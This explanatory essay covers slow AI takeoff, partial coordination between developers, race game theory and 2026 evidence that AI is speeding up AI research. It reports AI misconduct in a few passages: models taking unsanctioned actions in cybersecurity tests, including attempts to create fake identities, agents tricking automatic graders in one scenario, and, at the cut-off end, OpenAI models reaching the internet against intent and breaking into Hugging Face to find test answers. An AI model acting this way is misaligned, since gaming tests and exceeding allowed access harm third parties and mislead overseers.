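# Slow AI takeoff and how partial coordination could break down

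## What slow takeoff and partial coordination mean

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, that change takes years, and AI has large visible effects on work, science and government before it surpasses people at everything. Companies and governments then have time to respond, for instance by agreeing on how powerful a system anyone may train or which tests a system must pass before release. Such agreements rarely cover every developer or every dangerous activity. This partial coordination could slow the race to build stronger systems, but it could also break down partway through. People use most of these terms in conflicting ways.

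### How fast, and when

The speed of a takeoff is a separate question from its date. AI could reach human level in 2028 and take ten years to go far beyond it, or reach human level in 2060 and do so within a week. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about speed. A decade ago, people argued over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do more or less any intellectual work a person can) was twenty years off or more than a hundred. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect AGI within ten years, and differ from the worried mainly in expecting it to change the physical world very slowly. However, the people with the shortest timelines often have a mild version of AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff look longer because it is measured from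 an earlier point.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured takeoff in clock time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online survey of competing usages, describes Bostrom's interval as running from when a system is roughly human-level to when its intelligence vastly exceeds that of all present humanity combined. On Bostrom's scale, which the research group AI Impacts also sets out, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A five-year takeoff would be moderate on this scale but slow by the definition of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers who count anything from years to decades as slow. Their wider sense is the useful one for questions about coordination, because governments can act within years but hardly within days.

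Measuring takeoff in clock time requires deciding when AI reached human level, which is awkward because a system can far outdo people at one task while failing at another. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) used economic growth instead. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. An eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one. A takeoff that fails this test is fast. If output never doubles in a single year, the survey of definitions uses the term "no takeoff".

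Output that doubles in *n* years grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, so a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year and a one-year doubling means 100%. At 3% a year, the rate Christiano took as the starting point, output doubles in about 23 years. Even in the "slow" case, then, the world economy grows at about six times that starting rate before speeding up further.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of how abrupt this could feel. Suppose AI workers can replace human ones exactly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. If human output is one unit, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one unit to three, taking the total from two to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output. Over those four years the total rose from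 about one unit to two, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. Yet if human output stays flat, yearly growth over the five years is roughly 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100%. A government that waited for the 20% year before opening talks would have one year left before the doubling year began.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could leap ahead suddenly, thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. In a written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he predicts that regulation and habit will keep growth near 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone. Even if that forecast is wrong, AI could acquire dangerous abilities well before they affect the output figures. An agreement that took effect only once growth rose would then come too late, so Christiano's test is a poor alarm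 even though it works as a definition of takeoff speed.

### Smooth progress, slow progress and slow spread

The phrase "slow takeoff" can lead readers to confuse smooth progress, slow progress, and slow adoption. Progress is smooth when it comes without jumps. Katja Grace, whose definition the survey quotes, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it delivers at once. Progress is slow when little changes in a year. Adoption is slow when years pass between a technology's first working system and its wide use.

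Smooth progress can be very fast. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where height changes continuously but the slope is too steep to ski safely. The blog uses this comparison to introduce a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI takes only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Cotra and Piper make the same point about a single laboratory in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. Once its AI can fully replace its employees, the laboratory could multiply its workforce by 100,000, and if those AI workers did AI research, they might produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

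*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when ordinary products use it and when productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so AI may not repeat such long delays.

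A takeoff can be slow in one sense and fast in another. Suppose software for designing vaccines halves the time a design takes every three months, with no sudden jumps. After two years, a year's work takes about a day and a half, so progress has been both smooth and very fast. But if trials, factories and regulators still need as long as before, patients wait nearly as long for new vaccines, and the spread is slow. Yudkowsky made a similar remark about real vaccines in 2021, saying that researchers could already design one in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time.

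In an agreement on AI, rules that respond to job losses can follow the technology's slow spread. But rules against dangerous capabilities have to keep up with progress in the laboratory, because a system may be a threat before anyone outside has used it.

Some people who accept the idea of slow takeoff still object to the word "slow". The LessWrong writer Raemon makes this complaint in a post titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. If weaker systems speed up research and transform the economy along the way, AI has large effects earlier than it would if little happened until one sudden breakthrough. Yudkowsky disagrees, arguing that the slow path also reaches its peak later, so the two paths shouldn't be drawn as ending on the same day.

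### Four questions about an agreement

Coordination is partial when it covers only some actors, some activities or some means of enforcement. Nearly all real coordination is partial in one of these ways, so calling an agreement "partial" is less informative than saying whom it binds, what it limits, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published an open letter. It called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and over 30,000 people signed it (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The letter was fairly definite about what to limit, but it left nearly all of the coordination still to be done. Signing it did not bind any company or give inspectors the right to look inside one, and a developer that carried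 on training risked little more than some criticism.

A far stronger treaty, at the other end of the range, could have two governments cap the compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that any developer may use to train a system. Inspectors would visit the data centres, and a country that cheated would lose its supply of advanced chips. Coordination would still be partial, because a third country would be outside the treaty and the cap would not restrict better training methods, which would keep increasing what a given amount of compute can do.

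The answers also depend on one another. If a breach carries a penalty of 10 but inspectors catch only one breach in ten, a would-be cheat expects to lose 1. Doubling the detection rate deters as much as doubling the penalty, and if inspectors catch nothing, the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

### Free riding and defection

A free rider benefits from what others pay for. Economists study this with a game in which four people each have one coin and may pay it into a common pool. Every coin in the pool grows to 1.60, and all four share the pool equally. If everybody pays, each ends with 1.60. But each player gets back only 0.40 from their own contribution, so one who keeps the coin while the other three pay ends with 2.20.

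When people play such games repeatedly, early cooperation collapses into free riding after several rounds, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games*. In 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter restored stable cooperation by letting players punish free riders at a cost to themselves. The punishment paid off only after many rounds, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to enforce a new agreement between rivals.

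AI companies face the coordination problem in small matters as well as large ones. For example, Sarma and colleagues want them to measure how much of their own research AI has taken over, in formats they could share. Everyone would benefit from the warning these measurements would provide, but the first company to do this would bear the competitive and regulatory risk alone, so each has reason to wait.

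Defection is narrower than free riding. A defector accepts a limit and then breaks or secretly evades it to gain on those who keep it, while a free rider may never have agreed to any limit. The remedies differ because inspectors can catch a defector but have no authority to inspect a company or country that never signed.

### Two games

Game theorists have two standard models of the temptation to defect, and people who write about AI races disagree about which one applies. In both models, parties A and B each decide whether to keep a shared limit. The tables list A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers come from the encyclopedia entry *Stag hunt*.

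In the prisoner's dilemma, breaking the limit pays whatever the other side does:

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A breaks the limit | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the limit in both cases, and so does B, so both break it and each gets 1 when each could have had 2. A promise to keep the limit does not help, because each side does better by breaking the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for the payoffs: the temptation (3), the reward (2), the punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0).

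Suppose now that a party who breaks the limit while the other keeps it can expect a penalty of 2. The temptation falls from 3 to 1, every other number stays put, and the game becomes a stag hunt:

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A breaks the limit | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. A now does best by matching B's choice, so the situation is stable whether both keep the limit or both break it. A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to keep the limit. If that probability is *p*, keeping the limit is worth 2*p* to A on average and breaking it is worth 1, so A keeps it only if *p* is above one half. The book *The Stag Hunt* describes this as a tension between risk and mutual benefit. Trust matters here in a way it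 does not in a prisoner's dilemma, where A breaks the limit even when certain that B will keep it.

Penalties can turn the first table into the second. Fear can too, because winning a race is less tempting if it might destroy the winner. Sources therefore disagree about which game describes the AI race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, hold that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that the answer depends on how likely and how bad the players think a catastrophe would be. It concludes that, in a stag hunt, a treaty strictly needs no enforcement once each side is sure of the other, and that the hard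 part is verification. That seems right if both sides see the danger alike. If one government thinks catastrophe is likely and its rival thinks it is remote, they see different payoffs, and assurances alone will not hold the rival to the treaty.

### Time to agree and time to hold

A gradual takeoff could both help and hinder coordination. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect that it would let safety researchers see what kind of AI they are dealing with, and that as public concern spreads, perhaps hundreds of times as much work could go into achieving a good outcome. They also note that it gives competitors time to catch up. Each one that does is another party that an agreement must bind and inspectors must monitor. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that coordination is probably easier now than it will be later, because only a handful of companies work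 at the frontier. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but is not unambiguously safer.

The main problem in a slow takeoff is making an agreement last. A takeoff lasting a few days would leave no time to sign anything, but one lasting ten years gives negotiators time to reach an agreement, which the parties must then keep through changes of government, new competitors and systems that its drafters never saw. Small yearly risks add up. An agreement with a one-in-ten chance of collapse each year (a figure chosen only for illustration) has a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. A slower takeoff gives the parties more time to reduce the yearly risk, but they also have to keep it low for more years.

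## Why AI progress might stay gradual, and what the 2026 evidence says

An agreement can benefit from a slow takeoff only if the takeoff lasts years. It might, because better AI requires chips, electricity, experiments and human judgement as well as good ideas, and a shortage of any of these can slow progress. But AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI, and each improvement could help produce the next. The argument between these two views was mostly theoretical until 2025. In 2026 the leading companies began to release measurements from their own laboratories. These are evidence against an early plateau, but they don't establish how fast AI will improve over the next few years.

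### Chips, budgets and experiments

A developer can buy more compute, but only as much as the world's factories and power stations can supply, and new ones take years to build. Moving existing compute to a better use also brings quick gains, but only until the move is complete. This is roughly what happened with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and an automatic grader rewards its successes. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about ten times as much of this training as its predecessor, o1. The extra training helped about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens (fragments of text) before answering. A developer can accept such a poor return while reinforcement learning uses 1% of its compute, but two more tenfold increases would use all of it.

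*METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, forecast that AI progress would slow in 2026 and 2027. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. The post reported that this horizon had recently been doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The predicted slowdown has yet to appear. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were still rising fast and had become harder to measure.

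Experiments also slow progress. A researcher has to test an idea for better training on a small model and then on larger ones, and the largest training runs take three or four months, according to outside estimates cited in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for the run to finish, unless it can learn the same thing from a smaller run.

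In July 2026, METR tested how well AI does such work using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts the human cost of each further 1% gain at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Most of those hours went to ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already highly tuned version. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. AI cost less than human researchers for small improvements but more for large ones.

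The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the AI ideas usable in principle, though many were unoriginal. The result is already a little dated because both companies have since released stronger models, but it is still more informative than most tests of AI research ability. METR (2026) points out that few such tests compare the AI with people who have had more than a working week, and that an agent may solve textbook problems without being able to improve the best methods in use.

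### Tasks AI still does badly

If AI does half the work of a research project instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, the project finishes only twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work, the project goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It explains why AI that seems brilliant at many tasks may have only a modest effect on the pace of research. It also means that research could speed up quickly once AI can do the last few tasks, because automating those adds most of the speedup.

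OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows that the company's AI agents have uneven research abilities. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. People therefore remain central to OpenAI's research, as the company stresses.

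In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam takes such figures as evidence that the best-known forecasts are wrong, including *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. He argues that real work is much messier than a benchmark, where a computer can mark each answer right or wrong. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. This is a good reason to distrust predictions that by next year AI will do years of human work unaided, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stay slow, because success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail of this kind.

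### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for a long transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Inventors first improve the methods, then firms build useful products, and then people and organisations learn to work differently. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital, for example, can't safely hand decisions to a system just because it scores well on a test. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic transformation to take decades, with people keeping control of the important decisions.

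They have since clarified that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. In late 2025 they also published a statement of common ground with the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong AGI, and that strong AGI, if it came soon, would not be normal. The thesis therefore depends heavily on what happens inside AI laboratories, where slow adoption elsewhere does little to restrain progress.

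Many AI researchers have expected a long delay between AI being able to do all human work and AI being used to do it. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap comes partly from wording, since different framings of the same question can move the answers by ten or fifteen years. It still suggests respondents expected institutions, costs or public resistance to delay automation long after the technical problem was solved.

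AI companies, however, are the first to use their own AI. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Slow adoption elsewhere could still hold an AI company back by reducing the revenue that pays for its chips, but that would take time, and investors may keep paying in the meantime.

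### The feedback loop

Whether automated AI research speeds up without limit depends on how quickly new discoveries get harder to find. Suppose each doubling in the quality of AI software also doubles the amount of research AI can do in a given time. Progress then accelerates if each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the one before, because it arrives sooner. If each requires more than twice as much, doublings take longer and progress slows.

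Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) models both this loop and its limits, and is the source of the three-year estimate for going from 20% of jobs to all of them. One calculation shows why he expected such speed. If 20,000 researchers double software quality in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson supposed that a doubling would be a hundred times harder by the time AGI arrived, and so take 4 million. But training an AI takes so much more compute than running one that a developer could use a tenth of its training compute to run 100 million copies. If the copies all worked in parallel as well as people do, they would finish the doubling within a month.

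They wouldn't work that well, because 100 million researchers need chips for their experiments. Davidson described this with a formula that economists use when one input can only partly replace another:

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute and L is research labour, and the equal weights are for illustration. The lower ρ is, the more a shortage of one input limits output. Davidson set ρ at −0.5, drawing on comparable cases in economics. With compute fixed, multiplying research labour by 100 then multiplies output by only about 3.3, and even unlimited labour could not raise it more than fourfold. With ρ at 0, the same increase in labour would raise output tenfold.

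Even with this restraint, the model usually produced an explosion of progress, because AI also helped expand the supply of compute and investors paid for more of it. In the model, AI went from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in one to twelve months. Davidson's dates have held up poorly. He guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034, and his median for AI able to do every job was 2043. The mechanism has held up better, and newer forecasts reuse much of it.

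### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, maintains the most detailed current forecast. It defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. In the project's mid-2026 update, its forecasters' median estimates of the time between the two milestones ranged from 9 to 18 months, and their 90th percentiles ranged from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A gap of several years is therefore well within the range they consider possible, but none of them thinks it is the most likely outcome.

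These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as the technology allows. A treaty or law that slowed them would lengthen the takeoff, so the medians describe what happens if coordination fails or nobody attempts it. The mid-2026 version also accounts for the time needed to retrain an AI model before it can benefit from a new method, which lowered the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs. But the forecasting model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. One of the forecasters thinks that including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

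Estimates of when the passage begins are less robust. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. About three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The model relied at the time on METR's time horizons, but METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which offers an eight-parameter alternative, objected that one of the model's 33 parameters could by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

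The forecasters now give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo puts the present speed-up at 2 times and expects the automated coder to arrive when it reaches about 20 times. The gain over unaided work must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, until spring 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.04 times, a figure from a METR study that Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the gain starts at 0.04 and needs nearly nine doublings. That moves the date to 2030, which still doesn't give governments very long.

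### Scenarios written for governments

Officials have also prepared for slower progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes three plausible paths to 2030. Progress could slow or level off as developers run short of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically as AI begins to speed up AI research. The report came out in February, and within nine months METR had concluded that such a speed-up was probably already under way at Anthropic.

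The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), written for British policymakers, describes five scenarios without giving their probabilities. Two assume that progress slows, so in 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of intellectual tasks. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI widely and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Open Frontier", AI is no more capable than in "Slow Burn", but far more people and firms use it, many jobs disappear and security measures struggle to keep up.

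In two other scenarios in the set, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", progress continues on its existing trend until AI matches most people at most intellectual tasks. Labour markets adapt in the first, while AI displaces workers on a large scale in the second. These now seem more useful as gradual scenarios than the two slowdown scenarios. Either slowdown scenario could still come true by 2030, but progress would have to slow soon.

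The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote a more specific scenario, and events have tested it harder. In "The Plateau", from Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, developers run out of good training data, and synthetic data is a poor substitute. AI agents lose track of long tasks and learn to trick their automatic graders. Businesses adopt AI gradually, and investors stop paying for enormous data centres. Progress has levelled off by late 2026, and in early 2027 the leading company stakes everything on one last, much larger training run.

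The assumption about data now looks wrong, at least for OpenAI, whose basic models improved faster in 2026 than in the previous three years. Funding has also continued, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. The description of agents is about half right, since they still struggle with long tasks but now do useful research work. Slow adoption in complicated businesses remains plausible, although ChatGPT alone had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025.

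The scenario has two endings. In one, the huge training run disappoints and AI shares crash, but people keep finding good uses for the systems they already have. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival soon publishes a comparable model for anyone to download. Hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated attacks follows. So even if progress plateaus, governments could face a sudden emergency after years in which AI seemed manageable.

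### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

The most direct evidence concerns Anthropic. The company gave METR unusual access to confidential data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to remove non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The blogger thezvi quotes the conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A combined index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thought AI was likely responsible for most of the present acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It found no major bottleneck that would stop further gains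 within twelve months, but was not confident that it had looked in all the right places. According to *KI macht sich selber besser*, on the Italian news site stol.it, METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself.

Anthropic's programming output provides similar evidence, but interpreting it takes more guesswork. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies a researcher's total output more than doubled, even though coding is only part of the job. The calculation depends on the new code being as good as the old and no more verbose, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

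The jump in benchmark scores may have a less alarming explanation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, notes that this was mostly a jump by OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor more than a year later. Coding agents weren't yet good enough to have caused OpenAI's jump, so perhaps Anthropic's came from adopting the same training methods late.

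Other results from Epoch AI fit that explanation. Progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. It did not change on the fourth, a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that kind of work. If a new training method caused the acceleration, progress should continue at its new, higher speed, whereas it should keep getting faster if AI is the cause. One year of data from one company is too little to tell which is happening, and METR's redactions prevent outsiders from checking its reasons for favouring AI as the cause.

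### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released another kind of measurement, which tracks progress in pretraining. In this stage a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, before developers train it for particular uses. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model in 2026. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and a score of 0.76 means 47%.

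In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores OpenAI published, leaving out an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

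But the ratio of seven is a poor guide to the overall speed of AI progress, because the old rate was unusually slow. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while reasoning training made the models far more capable. Different ways of dividing text into tokens may also have distorted the comparison between older and newer models.

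The writer gw suggests a simple explanation for the 2026 acceleration. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use compute that it had not been able to exploit. If so, the acceleration came from the release of an overhang, and progress may slow again. OpenAI partly agrees, crediting long-term research and investment for most of the acceleration and automation for a smaller share. But it adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. A one-off catch-up is therefore a good explanation for 2026 but a less reliable basis for predicting progress in 2027.

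### What mathematics may imply

OpenAI thinks that AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. It bases this on mathematics, where a model with a score of about 0.76 suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind largely for the same reason. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

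An obvious weakness of the analogy is that a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, while an AI researcher usually has to run an experiment and wait for the result. OpenAI concedes that AI research relies more on experiments, but replies that people in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. If many such ideas remain, an AI that finds them could save a great deal of compute and time, but nobody knows how many there are.

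Others expect a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. His forecast differs from Patel's partly because they chose different milestones. AI could match every expert in 2030 and still need another decade to take over all work. They also disagree about whether a burst of discoveries in the laboratory is near.

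### How far a gradual path is still credible

A plateau before 2030 now looks unlikely, because progress would have to stall soon after a year in which it sped up on several measures, and the shortages that were expected to stall it have not yet done so. A takeoff lasting several years is still credible. The evidence of acceleration comes mostly from two companies, the largest jump has a plausible one-off cause, and AI still fails at many tasks that research depends on. But forecasters who model these limits in detail think going from automated coding to expert-level AI would more likely take less than two years if nobody deliberately slowed it.

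Slow adoption is the best-supported part of the gradual view, but it is a poor guide to how much time negotiators have.

The measurements should become clearer during 2027. A slower decline in OpenAI's log-perplexity or a steady growth rate at Anthropic would support the idea of a one-off catch-up. If that growth rate instead keeps rising and agents begin to succeed at the jobs they now fail three times out of four, the case for a gradual path will be much weaker.

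## Whether gradual progress makes agreement easier

Gradual progress gives rivals more time to agree on limits and better evidence about what to limit. It also gives new competitors time to catch up and investors time to put more money into AI. For years people argued over which effect would be stronger, with little evidence. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers. The reaction is the best evidence so far of what a warning like this can achieve while progress is still gradual.

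### Why it might help

Researchers can learn only so much about AI misbehavior before someone builds a system that misbehaves. If AI improves in small steps, deception or cheating should first appear in a system that people can still shut down, and they can test remedies on it before building a stronger one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that each generation of AI could help researchers make the next one safe. A sudden jump would spoil this plan, because the new system might behave in ways that neither the older AI nor its users understood. One reader of the post doubted that even small steps would be enough, since people will have trouble checking the work of an AI smarter than they are.

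A long takeoff also leaves time to correct bad rules. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and developers then learn to build dangerous models with less. A legislature could notice this and lower the threshold within a year or two, but would be very unlikely to do so within a week.

As AI changes ordinary work, more voters and officials see for themselves what is at stake. This shared experience matters most if the AI race is a stag hunt, in which each side will keep to a limit only if it expects the other to do the same. In that case, a warning that everyone sees can help even if experts learn nothing new from it, because each side learns that the other is worried.

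### Why it might not

A sudden danger can be easier to stop because it has a clear threshold. Before the first atomic test, physicists had to settle by calculation whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Developers whose AI improves a little every month never face such a decision. They could correctly judge each model to be only slightly riskier than the last, yet end up with a system that nobody would have approved at the start.

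Incidents can also become routine. Each one that ends without disaster looks like evidence that the next will too, although it is weak evidence of what a much stronger system would do. Many incidents had already occurred by August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

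Meanwhile, more companies reach the frontier. If each party to an agreement has an independent 95% chance of keeping it (an invented figure), the chance that all of them do is 81% with four parties but only 54% with twelve.

The commercial stakes grow too, often before the danger is plain. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July 2026 roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, and a record third of the country's wealth was in those shares. A government that slowed AI now would risk a fall in share prices that voters would feel at once, to protect them from a harm most have never seen. In a takeoff lasting a few weeks, investors would have no time to build such stakes.

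As a takeoff continues, a limit probably becomes easier to justify but harder to impose. The best time to agree on one would then be after the danger is visible but before too many companies and investors have a reason to resist.

### The argument for starting early

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* reconstructs the reasoning without fully endorsing it. When the post appeared, the few leading companies were all Western, and most of them took the risks seriously. Training also needed so much compute that outsiders could tell who was doing it. A later start might involve more companies in more countries and a larger compute overhang, which could turn one breakthrough into a sudden jump.

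The argument also assumes that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can then work on powerful systems. One reader of the post guessed that a six-month pause would mean losing about three months later on, since chips keep improving during a pause and developers partly catch up when it ends. Another thought that, for research on keeping AI under control, a month during takeoff was worth ten beforehand. If both are right, an early pause gains six months of ordinary time and loses the equivalent of thirty. This argues only against pausing too soon, because once takeoff has begun, the six months gained are also valuable and outweigh the three lost.

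Later events partly support the argument and partly weaken it. The leading American companies are still few enough to negotiate with one another, but Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up. By late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was writing in an essay of a "sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

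An early start also didn't clearly prevent an overhang, since OpenAI's jump in pretraining in 2026 may have come from one. This supports another reader's objection that a company can make AI arrive somewhat sooner but can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology.

The argument's most important assumption is that the leading companies would coordinate and slow down once a test revealed dangerous abilities, and a test revealed such abilities in July 2026.

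### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had meant to keep them off the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

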